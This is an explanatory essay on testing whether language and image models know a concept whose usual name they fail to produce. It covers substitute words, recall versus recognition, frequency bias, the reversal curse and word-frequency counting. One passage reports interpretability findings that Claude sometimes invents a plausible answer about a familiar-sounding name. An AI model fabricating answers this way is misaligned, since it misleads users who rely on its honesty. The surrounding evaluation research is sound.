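# Testing whether an AI model knows a concept it does not name: substitute words and related probes

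## What a missing word does and does not show

An AI model may have learned a concept, meaning what a word stands for, without learning the usual word for it. Researchers often test a model's knowledge by asking it to name the bird that fits a description or draw the flower that a name stands for, and they count a wrong answer as a gap in its knowledge. But a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because it may lack only the name that the test expects. One way to check is to replace that name with a substitute word, which is another word or short phrase for the same concept, and see whether the result changes.

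Thorn apple, also called datura, is a poisonous plant with trumpet-shaped flowers. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes what two programs that make pictures from written descriptions drew when given each name. Given "thorn apple", Stable Diffusion XL drew an apple with thorns, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a flower but wrongly added thorns to it. Given "datura", both drew the right flower. Anyone who had tried only "thorn apple" would have wrongly concluded that neither system had learned what the plant looks like. Both systems date from 2023, so these results may not hold for current ones.

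In that example, the model received a word and produced a picture. Tests of language models more often ask a question that the model must answer with the word, and the same doubt arises.

### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about judging the abilities of such models, gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then has no direct access to the individual letters, so the paper treats mistakes about them as more like a limit of perception than a failure of thought.

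The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates them, mixing in information from the rest of the text. The numbers between input and output are the model's internal activity. At the end the model computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

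The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or one that it draws at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. The probability of a word in three tokens is therefore a product:

P(word) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂)

Suppose a word is split into three tokens. The first has a probability of 0.2, and each of the other two has a probability of 0.9 once the tokens before it are in place. The whole word then has a probability of about 0.16, mostly because the first token is unlikely. If the software samples from the model's probabilities, the word will be missing from about five answers in six. If it always picks the most probable token and another word starts with a more probable one, the word will never appear, even though the model assigned it a probability of 0.16. Someone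 who reads only the answer can't tell which other words were likely.

A model seems to form a concept and choose the word for it at different points. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku responded when researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages. In each language, the same features (patterns of internal activity that researchers can tie to a meaning) became active for smallness and oppositeness. They triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

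Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar order in models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The early layers mostly handled language-specific material, which for Arabic included putting split words back together. The middle layers relied on features shared across languages, and the late layers became language-specific again. By changing a small set of features in the final layers, the researchers could suppress one output language and substitute another. This is better evidence than the layer-by-layer pattern alone, because it shows that the choice of words depends on those late features. The main models were small, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The pattern also appeared in Meta's larger Llama-3.2-1B, but not in a model with only four layers.

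### Four situations, two kinds of answer

A single-word test infers whether a model knows a concept from how it handles one word. This conflates three questions: whether the model represents the concept, whether it links the word to the concept, and whether it produces the word when asked. In the thorn apple case, the image systems represented the plant but linked its usual name to apples and thorns.

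A model can also fail only at the last step, producing the word. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B, an openly downloadable language model, a definition of unilateralism, the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. The model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it picked "unilateralism" out of four options in every order they tried, and it produced the word when they gave it the first letter.

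If one leaves the link aside for a moment, there are four possibilities.

| | Word produced | Word not produced |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | A correct answer, which holds up when the question changes. | A wrong answer or none, often a fluent near miss. Another word, a hint or a list of options may bring out the knowledge. |
| Concept absent | A correct answer, from a memorized phrase or a lucky guess. It tends to break down under further questions. | A wrong answer or none, which may be just as fluent. Other words and hints should not help, unless they give the answer away. |

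A single-word test shows whether a model uses a word, but the researcher wants to know whether it has the concept. A model that has the concept and one that lacks it can give the same first answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the two misleading results with a student who passes by cheating, without the knowledge, and a student who has the knowledge but fails from nerves.

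A fluent answer also does not show whether the model knows the concept. The model that confidently gave the wrong answer "isolationism" could still recognize the right word. Anthropic describes equally confident wrong answers where the model lacks the knowledge. Claude declines by default to answer a question when it lacks the information, but a feature for familiar names can switch that default off. If the name is familiar but Claude has learned nothing else about the person, it may then invent a plausible reply.

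The top right cell has had less attention than the bottom left. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models are quick to suspect that a success is hollow but much slower to ask whether a failure is superficial. They attribute this to a reasonable wish not to read human abilities into machines. But a test that guards against only one of these two errors will give skewed results.

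### Competence and performance

Linguists have had terms for this gap since 1965, when Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, free of memory limits, distractions and slips. For example, someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim".

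That last example comes from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), which also describes two investigations with opposite results. Babies drop their toys as if they expected nothing to fall. But when psychologists show them a puppet show in which one object rests on a surface and another floats unsupported, they stare longer at the floating one. Poor control of their hands had hidden their knowledge that unsupported objects fall. Chimpanzees do not pick up English even when they grow up among people who speak it. Their vocal tract might have been the only obstacle, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even without having to speak, it became much more likely that the failure reflected a real lack of ability.

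If the model does well with a substitute word, the original word was the obstacle. Failure with several good substitutes strengthens the case that the model lacks the concept.

*Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* reports an objection by the linguist Katzir that language models lack the distinction between competence and performance, and adds that a model can produce sentences from its training text without having competence as humans do. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the problem by defining the terms without reference to human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

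This answers the objection, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions", because a generous enough tester could excuse any failure by saying that conditions were poor. A tester can guard against this by naming the obstacle, removing it, and leaving the rest of the task unchanged. A 2024 experiment by Hu and Frank, which Millière and Rathkopf discuss, shows how. It tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar, using pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". In one version, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better. In the other, they only compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results, so asking for an explicit verdict had hidden part of the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in a test about other people's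 false beliefs, where a model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability.

Vocabulary can be an obstacle of this sort. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the vocabulary of reasoning problems changed the ranking of the models, which makes it hard to treat the results as a ranking of reasoning ability. According to the paper, a model may also score higher because it succeeds on a wider range of problems, without being competent across the whole family. Likewise, a model that succeeds once with a substitute word may not have a general grasp of the concept.

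An image generator can be able to draw something before an ordinary instruction gets it to do so. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. During training, the researchers could get a small blue circle by altering a model's internal activity well before the ordinary instruction produced one. They compare this to a bilingual person who mostly speaks one language and uses the other only when something calls for it. The pictures were deliberately simple, and the researchers hypothesize that the finding extends to larger models.

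### Available but not accessible

Memory psychologists distinguish between available and accessible information, a narrower distinction that fits missing words more closely. Information is available if it is in memory and accessible if the person can retrieve it at that moment. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that a person cannot recall now but may recall later or recognize in a list. Giving a word without seeing it is called production, and picking it from a list is called recognition.

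Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) ran the classic experiment, reported in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They played recorded word lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analyzed the results of 929 of them. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. The recording named each category before its words, for example "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", and the students knew that they had to remember only the words. Afterwards, half of each class received a booklet with numbered blank lines, and the other half received one with the category names printed in it. Both halves had had the same experience until then, so any difference in recall had to come from retrieval.

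The students with category names recalled more words on all nine kinds of list, although the difference was not statistically significant for the 12-word list with four words per category. The gain was largest on the 48-word list with one word per category, where students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without, an increase of 126 percent. When the students who had started with blank lines then received the category names, they recalled more words than before on every list except the 12-word list with four words per category.

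Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether students who saw a category name such as "weapons" might simply be guessing words such as "bomb". They used the list with the smallest significant difference, where students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words than students without. The researchers estimated, from norms of which words people think of first for each category, that lucky guesses would account for only 0.16 correct words. The actual difference in correct words was more than ten times that.

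Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that nobody can infer what is available in memory from what is accessible. Recalling a word after a hint is evidence that it was in memory, but failing to recall it doesn't show that it was gone. Even with the category names, students missed about a quarter of the words on the longest list with one word per category. Those words may have been gone, or a stronger hint might have brought them back.

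A recognition test would have been simpler, but Tulving and Pearlstone considered such tests "only partly relevant". A recognition test shows the person the whole word, and they only have to judge whether it was on the list, which takes less information than reproducing it. Recognition is also not always easier than recall. *When is recall higher than recognition?* describes an experiment with word pairs in which people who saw the first word of a pair recalled the second better than they recognized it.

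### Where the comparison with memory stops

Xia and colleagues apply Tulving and Pearlstone's idea of availability without accessibility to language models. For a model, the phrase describes results in which a plain request fails and a hint succeeds. It does not imply that the model contains a store of words and a separate process that searches it.

The evidence is also weaker than in the classroom, where Tulving and Pearlstone had played every word to every student minutes earlier. A researcher testing a model often doesn't know whether or how the word appeared in its training data, and a hint may help the model work out an answer it would not otherwise have reached. Xia and colleagues say their controls cannot distinguish retrieving a word from searching known words for one that fits both the definition and the hint. Recognition tests have a similar weakness, because a model can choose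 the option that best fits a definition without having stored the link between the two.

Such results do not show that a model has the feeling of a word on the tip of the tongue. When the researchers let models report that state, the reports did not distinguish the words a model could recognize from those it could not. The researchers also did not test people on the same items, so differences from published human figures may come from the materials.

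A method that works on people relies on background assumptions about people. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) include the use of tests designed for humans among the habits that the field should question. Millière and Rathkopf describe what can go wrong even when people and models seem to take the same test. In one comparison of how people and language models handle deeply nested sentences, people did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

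## Why a model can hold a concept and still not produce its word

Qwen2.5-72B failed to produce "unilateralism" from its definition but picked the word out of a list, so the problem probably lay in getting from the concept to the word. Researchers have studied four possible causes. The word may be rare, or its position in the output layer may make it hard to produce. The answer may have to be in a language that the model writes poorly. Or the model may have learned to go from the word to its meaning but not from the meaning to the word. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others, and each implies a different result when a substitute word is tested.

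### Common words have a head start

The last step of a language model's calculation tends to favor common words. At that point the model has a list of numbers, h, for the current position in the text, and it stores another list, w, for each token in its vocabulary. To get a token's score, it multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products, written h · w. Some models first add a third list, the bias b, which is the same for every text. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this, and its score is

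s = (h + b) · w = h · w + b · w

The first term depends on the context. The second never changes for a given token, so it raises or lowers that token everywhere.

*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that this fixed term correlates with word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the smallest GPT-2 model. When the researchers removed the bias from four sizes of GPT-2 and two of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in a text, common words lost probability and rare words gained it. They measured the change by comparing each model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Without the bias, the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2 but only to 0.17 in the two largest.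 In BERT it roughly doubled.

A small example shows how such a bias can hide a concept. Suppose that a definition leaves two candidates. The rare word fits better and has a content score of 2.0, while a common near miss has 1.5. On content alone, the rare word's probability is

exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.5)) ≈ 0.62

Now add a bias of −1.0 to the rare word and +0.5 to the common one. The scores become 1.0 and 2.0, and the rare word's probability falls to about 0.27. Software that takes the most probable word will now give the near miss, although the content scores have not changed. (With more candidates, near-synonyms would also divide the probability among themselves.)

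The bias helps the model predict text, because common words are more likely to occur. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed it from the smallest GPT-2, the model became much worse at predicting human text. Halving it in the second-largest GPT-2 made the output more varied with almost no drawback. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at predicting when a rare word fits the context.

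Many newer models have no such bias, but they can favor common words in other ways. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, five of which lack the parameter that Kobayashi and colleagues studied. In Pythia, Mistral, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, a few positions in h had extreme values on most inputs and gave common tokens a nearly constant boost. When the researchers set Pythia's 36 such positions, out of 5,120, to zero, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens on the test texts instead of 7,504, and its accuracy fell from 43.0 to 34.3 percent.

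The 36 positions kept boosting "the" even in contexts where Pythia correctly predicted "States", but the other positions boosted "States" enough to outweigh them. A rare word therefore needs strong support from the context to appear. The other three models, from the OPT, Gemma and Stable LM families, did not show this pattern, so the mechanism is evidently not essential.

Fine-tuning may add a second preference for common words. Developers often fine-tune a language model against a reward model, a program that scores its answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten reward models' scores for single tokens with how common those words are in English. All ten scored common words higher on a prompt about the best thing, eight did so on a prompt about the greatest thing, and seven on a prompt about the worst thing. The effect remained after the researchers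 allowed for common words being more positive on average. Researchers do not yet know how much of this preference carries over to the fine-tuned language models.

### How many failures frequency explains

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested whether the head start for common words decides many answers, using factual questions and eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They split the score of each answer's first token into a baseline, which is the score the token gets from the average of h over all the questions, and a remainder specific to the question. In 67 to 82 percent of failures, the baseline favored the wrong token that won. Baseline scores also rose with token frequency, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57.

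Yet when Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of h associated with frequency, the right token came first in only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of the failures. A random change of the same size put it first in 0.5 to 2.1 percent. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of correct answers put it first in 83 to 92 percent. That edit requires knowing the answer, so it can't show why the support was missing. It also fixed only the first token, and most of the full answers were still wrong.

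Ruscio and Thompson also tested questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. They copied the internal activity entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failed one. This made the right token the top prediction in 56 to 89 percent of the failed runs, while activity from a different question did so in at most 12 percent. The answer was equally common in both formats, so its frequency can't explain why the model succeeded in only one.

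For factual answers, then, word frequency influences which word the model produces, but weak support from the context matters more. This may be different when the model has to supply the word for a definition. "Isolationism" and "unilateralism" are close in meaning, so their content scores may also be close, and a small advantage from frequency could then decide which word the model produces. The experiment did not test such pairs.

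### Can a word be impossible to produce?

Each token's list w gives the coordinates of a point in space. Because a score is a product of two lists, the position of a word's point relative to the others can limit the word's probability. The convex hull of the points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that if a word's point lies inside the hull, then in every context at least one word on the hull is at least as probable. The theorem assumes that scores have no separate bias term for each word.

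To see why, note that any point inside the hull is a weighted average of corner points:

w = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λₙwₙ, where no λ is negative and they add up to one

Multiplying by h gives the same average of the corner words' scores:

h · w = λ₁(h · w₁) + λ₂(h · w₂) + … + λₙ(h · wₙ)

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some corner word scores at least as high as the inner word.

Suppose three corner words are at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, −4), and an inner word is at (1, 1). When h points straight at the inner word, as h = (1, 1) does, that word scores 2, but the first two corner words each score 4. Making h longer in the same direction widens the gap. For any h, at least one corner word is at least as probable as the inner word, so the inner word's probability can never exceed 50 percent. Software that always picks the most probable token will not choose the inner word unless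 there is a tie, but software that samples might.

Demeter and colleagues give the example of "the United States of", after which "America" should be almost certain. If the point for "America" were inside the hull, the model could not give the word such a high probability. The researchers found large effects in small models. In one with 50 dimensions (the number of entries in h), the 500 inner words with the highest peak probabilities peaked at 0.004 percent on average, against 44.3 percent for the equivalent outer words. In a better type of model with 200 dimensions, the figures were 40.0 and 97.3 percent. The researchers could identify inner words only approximately.

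Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replied with an exact test that also handles bias terms. The test checks whether any h would score a given token above all the others. If none would, the token can never rank first. They found no such tokens in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all were stray characters or odd fragments. The only two recognizable word stems were "erecti" and a capitalized piece of the Russian for "preliminary". The models could usually translate without these tokens because they had other ways to spell the same words.

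More dimensions leave more room for each word to have its own direction. Grivas and colleagues estimated that in a randomly arranged layer with 10,000 tokens, about 30 dimensions are enough to let every token come first. The models that Macocco and colleagues studied have between 3,584 and 5,120. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that having fewer dimensions than tokens need not prevent the right token from coming first, and looks instead for harm in how such a layer trains. Grivas and colleagues had similarly suggested that a model might struggle to learn an h that puts a rare token first, because their search took longest to find one for rare tokens. But when a large current model doesn't produce an ordinary word, the reason is unlikely to be that the word can't come first.

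### The right concept in the wrong language

A model may reach the right concept and then fail to express it in the language it has to answer in. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with single words in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*. They chose 400 English words and collected translations and synonyms from Google Translate. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs).

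The researchers used the logit lens to see what a model had before the end. This method applies the model's final scoring step to its internal activity at an earlier layer and reads off the word that would have come out there. They counted an earlier layer as correct if its word had the right meaning in any language except the source language. For each word x, they defined the translation loss as

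TL(x) = E(x) − F(x)

Here E(x) is 1 if any layer before the last is correct, F(x) is 1 if the final answer is correct in the target language, and each is 0 otherwise. A loss of 1 means that an earlier layer had the right meaning but the final answer was wrong. The translation loss proportion is the total loss divided by the number of wrong final answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 words wrong, and an earlier layer was correct for 36 of those 60 and for all 40 words the model got right. The proportion is then 36/60, or 60 percent.

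Translation loss accounted for more than half of the failures in 65 percent of the language pairs in Aya-23 and 78 percent in Llama-3.1. It accounted for 91 percent of Llama-3.1's failures from Spanish into Marathi. When translating from Telugu into other languages, Aya-23 mostly failed to identify the meaning of the Telugu word. An earlier layer was correct for only about a quarter of the words, and translation loss accounted for just 17.5 percent of the failures.

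These proportions are probably somewhat too high, because the earlier layers get several attempts in dozens of languages while the final layer gets one attempt in one language, and because a valid translation counts as a failure if Google Translate did not list it. The broader pattern is harder to dismiss, since accuracy in the earlier layers stayed fairly steady across target languages while final accuracy collapsed for those with little training text. The two stages are not fully separate, however, as Aya-23's accuracy in the earlier layers on Spanish words was 33 percentage points lower when the target was Amharic than when it was English. In a check on four language pairs, the larger Llama-3.1-70B gave more correct final answers, but translation loss still explained a high share of its failures.

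The logit lens shows that a word can be read from a layer, but not that the model uses it. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) went further by changing the activity inside Llama 2 7B. They used two prompts, one to translate "book" from German into Italian and one to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the activity at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied an early layer, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". From about layer 12 it gave the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 17 the Italian for "book". So the copied activity could change the language of the answer without changing the concept.

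That result alone doesn't show whether the model has a separate concept of a book for each language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activity for "book" over prompts in five input languages and used the average to replace the activity for "lemon" in the French prompt. The model gave the Chinese for "book", with a higher probability than when the activity came from a single prompt. This suggests a shared concept, because averaging separate concepts should have produced a muddle. Averaging also raised the probability of the correct translation in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya-23. With the averages, Llama 2 could also write definitions about as good as those it wrote when it saw the word itself.

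The researchers tested simple concepts and did not include words that lack an equivalent in other languages. Later work by Harrasse and colleagues supports the same conclusion, finding that languages share the middle layers while the final layers are language-specific. A rare technical term in English may resemble a word in a language with little training text, since the model has seldom seen either, but these experiments did not test that.

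### Learning a word in one direction

A dictionary gives a word and then its meaning. A test that gives the meaning and asks for the word reverses that order, and a model can learn one order without the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts about people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 wordings of each fact. When the name came first in training, the model gave the right description for a name 50.0 percent of the time, but never the right name for a description. When the description came first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time and the right description for a name 0.1 percent of the time.

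In the group trained with the name first, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training set, so looking at the model's probabilities would not have revealed the knowledge either. Models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so the failure was not due to an inability to make the inference. Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This comparison is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knew in which orders GPT-4 had seen the names during training.

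The cause seems to be how next-token prediction trains a model. The sentence "datura is a poisonous plant with trumpet-shaped flowers" trains a model to predict the description from "datura", but hardly trains it to predict "datura" from the description. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) explains this mathematically. The weights that raise the score of B when the model is given A differ from those that raise the score of A when it is given B. If the pair appears only with A before B, training barely changes the second set.

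Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few items make up much of any large text and most items are rare. A rare word may therefore appear only a few times, always before its explanation. To address this, they also trained models on reversed text.

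Other remedies also work, so the reversal curse is not a fixed limit of language models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to the training objective. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) overcomes it by adding regularizing examples to the training data, even in a one-layer model. But a model that passes in both directions may not store the fact as a single record. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that reversal succeeds only when training explicitly makes the model predict the missing item. Their measurements of internal activity suggest that even then the model stores the two directions separately. This is compatible with a concept shared across languages, because a model can have one representation of a plant and still need separate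 links to and from its name.

The asymmetry persists in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on facts from Wikipedia. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but no harder when they chose from a list. A list may help because the model can work in the direction it has learned, taking each word in turn and checking whether the description follows. Letting the models reason before answering helped most on hard cases, including reversed questions.

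A fair test of reversal needs a description that fits only one word. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two sides of a sentence does not always produce a valid question. Datura is a poisonous plant, but "hemlock" is also a correct answer to a request for "a poisonous plant". *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) adds that tests in ordinary language do not separate the effect of direction from other influences, including how common each side is. A definition usually consists of common words, so a model that must produce a rare word from its definition may be hindered by both the direction and the word's rarity.

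### What to expect from a substitute word

| Obstacle | When a substitute word should help | What else one should see |
|---|---|---|
| The word is rare | It is more common than the usual word. | The usual word is often a close runner-up. |
| The word lies inside the hull | Its own tokens can come first, however rare they are. | The usual word's trapped token never comes first in any context. |
| The model writes the language poorly | It belongs to a language the model writes well. | The logit lens may show the right meaning in an earlier layer. |
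| The model learned only word to meaning | The training text often put the meaning before the substitute. | The model can explain the usual word when it sees it. |

The first two obstacles affect only words that the model has to produce. A word in the question doesn't need to score higher than other words in the output layer, so neither obstacle can explain why an image generator misread "thorn apple".

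The predictions also overlap. The output layer favors a common substitute, but that substitute has probably also appeared after its own description more often than a rare word has. If the model produces the substitute, it can express the concept, but this doesn't show which obstacle kept it from producing the original word. Ruscio and Thompson's results are a reason for caution about attributing the difference to the output layer, since offsetting word frequency there corrected few answers.

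A model can also fail to produce any of the names for a concept it holds. If the training text always gave a plant's names before its description, a model might not produce any of the names from the description but still describe the plant correctly when given any one of them. A tester should therefore also give the model the names and ask what they mean before concluding that the concept is missing.

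## Choosing substitute words and counting how common they are

These predictions depend on the substitute standing for the same concept as the usual word and on the tester knowing how common each word is. The tester finds substitutes by defining the concept, listing its other names, counting how often each occurs, discarding ambiguous names, and checking that the rest refer to the same thing.

### From a definition to a list of names

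The definition comes first because a name can stand for several concepts. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete. The definition also sets how broad the concept is. If "thorn apple" means the whole genus *Datura*, then "datura" is a substitute, but "jimsonweed", which names one species, is too narrow.

Candidate names can come from a thesaurus, a language model or, for living things, a catalogue of species. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the GBIF catalogue to build Bio-VQA, a test of 18 openly downloadable models that answer questions about pictures. The catalogue lists *Felis concolor* as another scientific name for the puma, *Puma concolor*, so the researchers could accept either. But some of its common names were in Swedish, Danish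 or Norwegian, which would have made correct English answers look wrong, so the researchers replaced them with English names from other databases.

Exact synonyms are scarce. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) searched for synonyms using ChatGPT, a thesaurus and Google's image search, but for "golf ball" and "chain saw" they found only minor variations, such as "golfing ball". When a word has no exact synonym, a tester has to use a substitute that changes the test a little.

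A near-synonym may name a neighboring concept, as "isolationism" does when it replaces "unilateralism". A translation keeps the concept but also tests the model's grasp of the other language, and it can have the same problem as the original word. For example, the German for "thorn apple" is "Stechapfel", which also contains the word for apple.

Broader terms make the test easier. When Rayeed and colleagues asked models to classify the same pictures at different levels, the models gave the right phylum 72.5 percent of the time on average, the right family 38.2 percent and the right scientific name 12.3 percent. Half the pictures showed chordates, the phylum that includes all animals with backbones, so a program that always answered "Chordata" would have scored 50 percent on phylum. A model that succeeds with "flower" in place of "thorn apple" has therefore shown much less knowledge.

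A tester can always describe a concept instead of naming it, but the description may supply the knowledge being tested. *TaxaAdapter* (2026) compared image generators given a species' full scientific classification with the same generators given a detailed description of its appearance. With the description, the share of pictures that a classifier assigned to the right species rose from 1.8 to 11.7 percent for FLUX.1-dev and from 1.9 to 13.2 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5. But a generator can draw a brown back and a white belly on request without knowing which bird has them. A description is safer when it leaves out the fact being tested. For example, a tester can describe how datura looks and then ask whether the plant is poisonous.

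### Counting words and counting concepts

A rare word can stand for a common concept, so a tester needs to count the two separately. Let n(w, c) be the number of times that the training text uses the word w for the concept c. The frequency of the concept is the total over all its names:

F(c) = Σ_w n(w, c)

A text search gives something else, namely every use of a word in any sense:

N(w) = Σ_c n(w, c)

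Suppose a text contains "puma" 1,000 times, 400 times for the animal and 600 times for the shoe brand. It also contains "cougar" 500 times and "mountain lion" 300 times, always for the animal. The concept's frequency is then 1,200 (400 + 500 + 300). A text search would make "puma" look like the animal's most common name, although the text calls the animal "cougar" more often.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for entities, meaning particular things with names. It uses text in which software has linked each mention to its entity, and counts both all mentions of an entity and those that use a particular name. Replacing one name with another changes n(w, c) but not F(c), so a substitute can help distinguish a rare name from a rare concept.

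The best text to search is the model's own training text, which some developers publish. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 1.4 trillion tokens that can count the occurrences of a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Researchers can also limit the count to the text a model had been trained on by a given point, as *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) does for Pythia and *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does for OLMo 2.

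When a model's training text is secret, a tester needs a reference corpus. *The Frequency Confound* also uses wordfreq, a software library that combines several large sources to estimate how common a word is in general use. Popularity on Wikipedia is another rough guide for entities. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this popularity correlates strongly with how often entities appear in OLMo's training text.

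Research on image models also supports using one collection of data as a stand-in for another. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in collections of captioned images. Across four collections of 3 million to 400 million images, the correlations between the counts were 0.63 to 0.97. Broadly the same concepts are common in each collection, but the name used for a concept may differ between collections.

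The counting method also matters. For a name of several words, Udandarao and colleagues counted captions that contained all the words, in any position. A caption about a thorn on an apple tree would count toward "thorn apple". An exact phrase search avoids this but misses the spelling "thornapple". Captions can also leave out what a picture shows or mention what it doesn't. The researchers found that in 5 to 36 percent of image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the image and caption had no concept from their list in common. For image models, they therefore counted only pairs in which both the caption and the image matched the concept.

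Researchers usually compare the logarithms of counts. Udandarao and colleagues found that the accuracy of image-recognition models rose by about the same amount each time a concept became ten times more common:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ F(c)

Removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test images did not eliminate the pattern. If the pattern holds for names as it does for concepts, a substitute only twice as common as the usual word will make little difference, because doubling a count adds just 0.3 to its base-10 logarithm.

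Words that never occur are a problem because the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization* leaves them out, partly because a count of zero may mean that the software failed to link a mention. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives each absent word a count of one. A tester who left them out would lose the rarest substitutes, so it is better to keep them and mark them as absent.

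### Discarding ambiguous names and checking the rest

*Pretraining Exposure* screens names by asking a language model which candidates on a list refer only to the intended entity. A strict screen would reject "puma". It may also reject many of the most common substitutes, because common words tend to have more meanings. Alternatively, the tester can keep an ambiguous name and state the category, as in "a photo of an animal: a puma". The tester should then add the category to the usual word as well, because stating it can itself improve results. Roth and colleagues found that stating categories such as "food" or "bird" raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 59.0 percent across eight image-recognition tests.

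The remaining names must also mean the same thing as the original concept. To check this, Bui and colleagues had Stable Diffusion draw each candidate and a separate program classify the pictures. They kept a synonym if the original concept was among the program's top five guesses for more than half of the pictures. "Waste collection vehicle" passed, with "garbage truck" as the top guess for 97.5 percent of its pictures, compared with 83.2 percent for pictures drawn from the phrase "garbage truck" itself.

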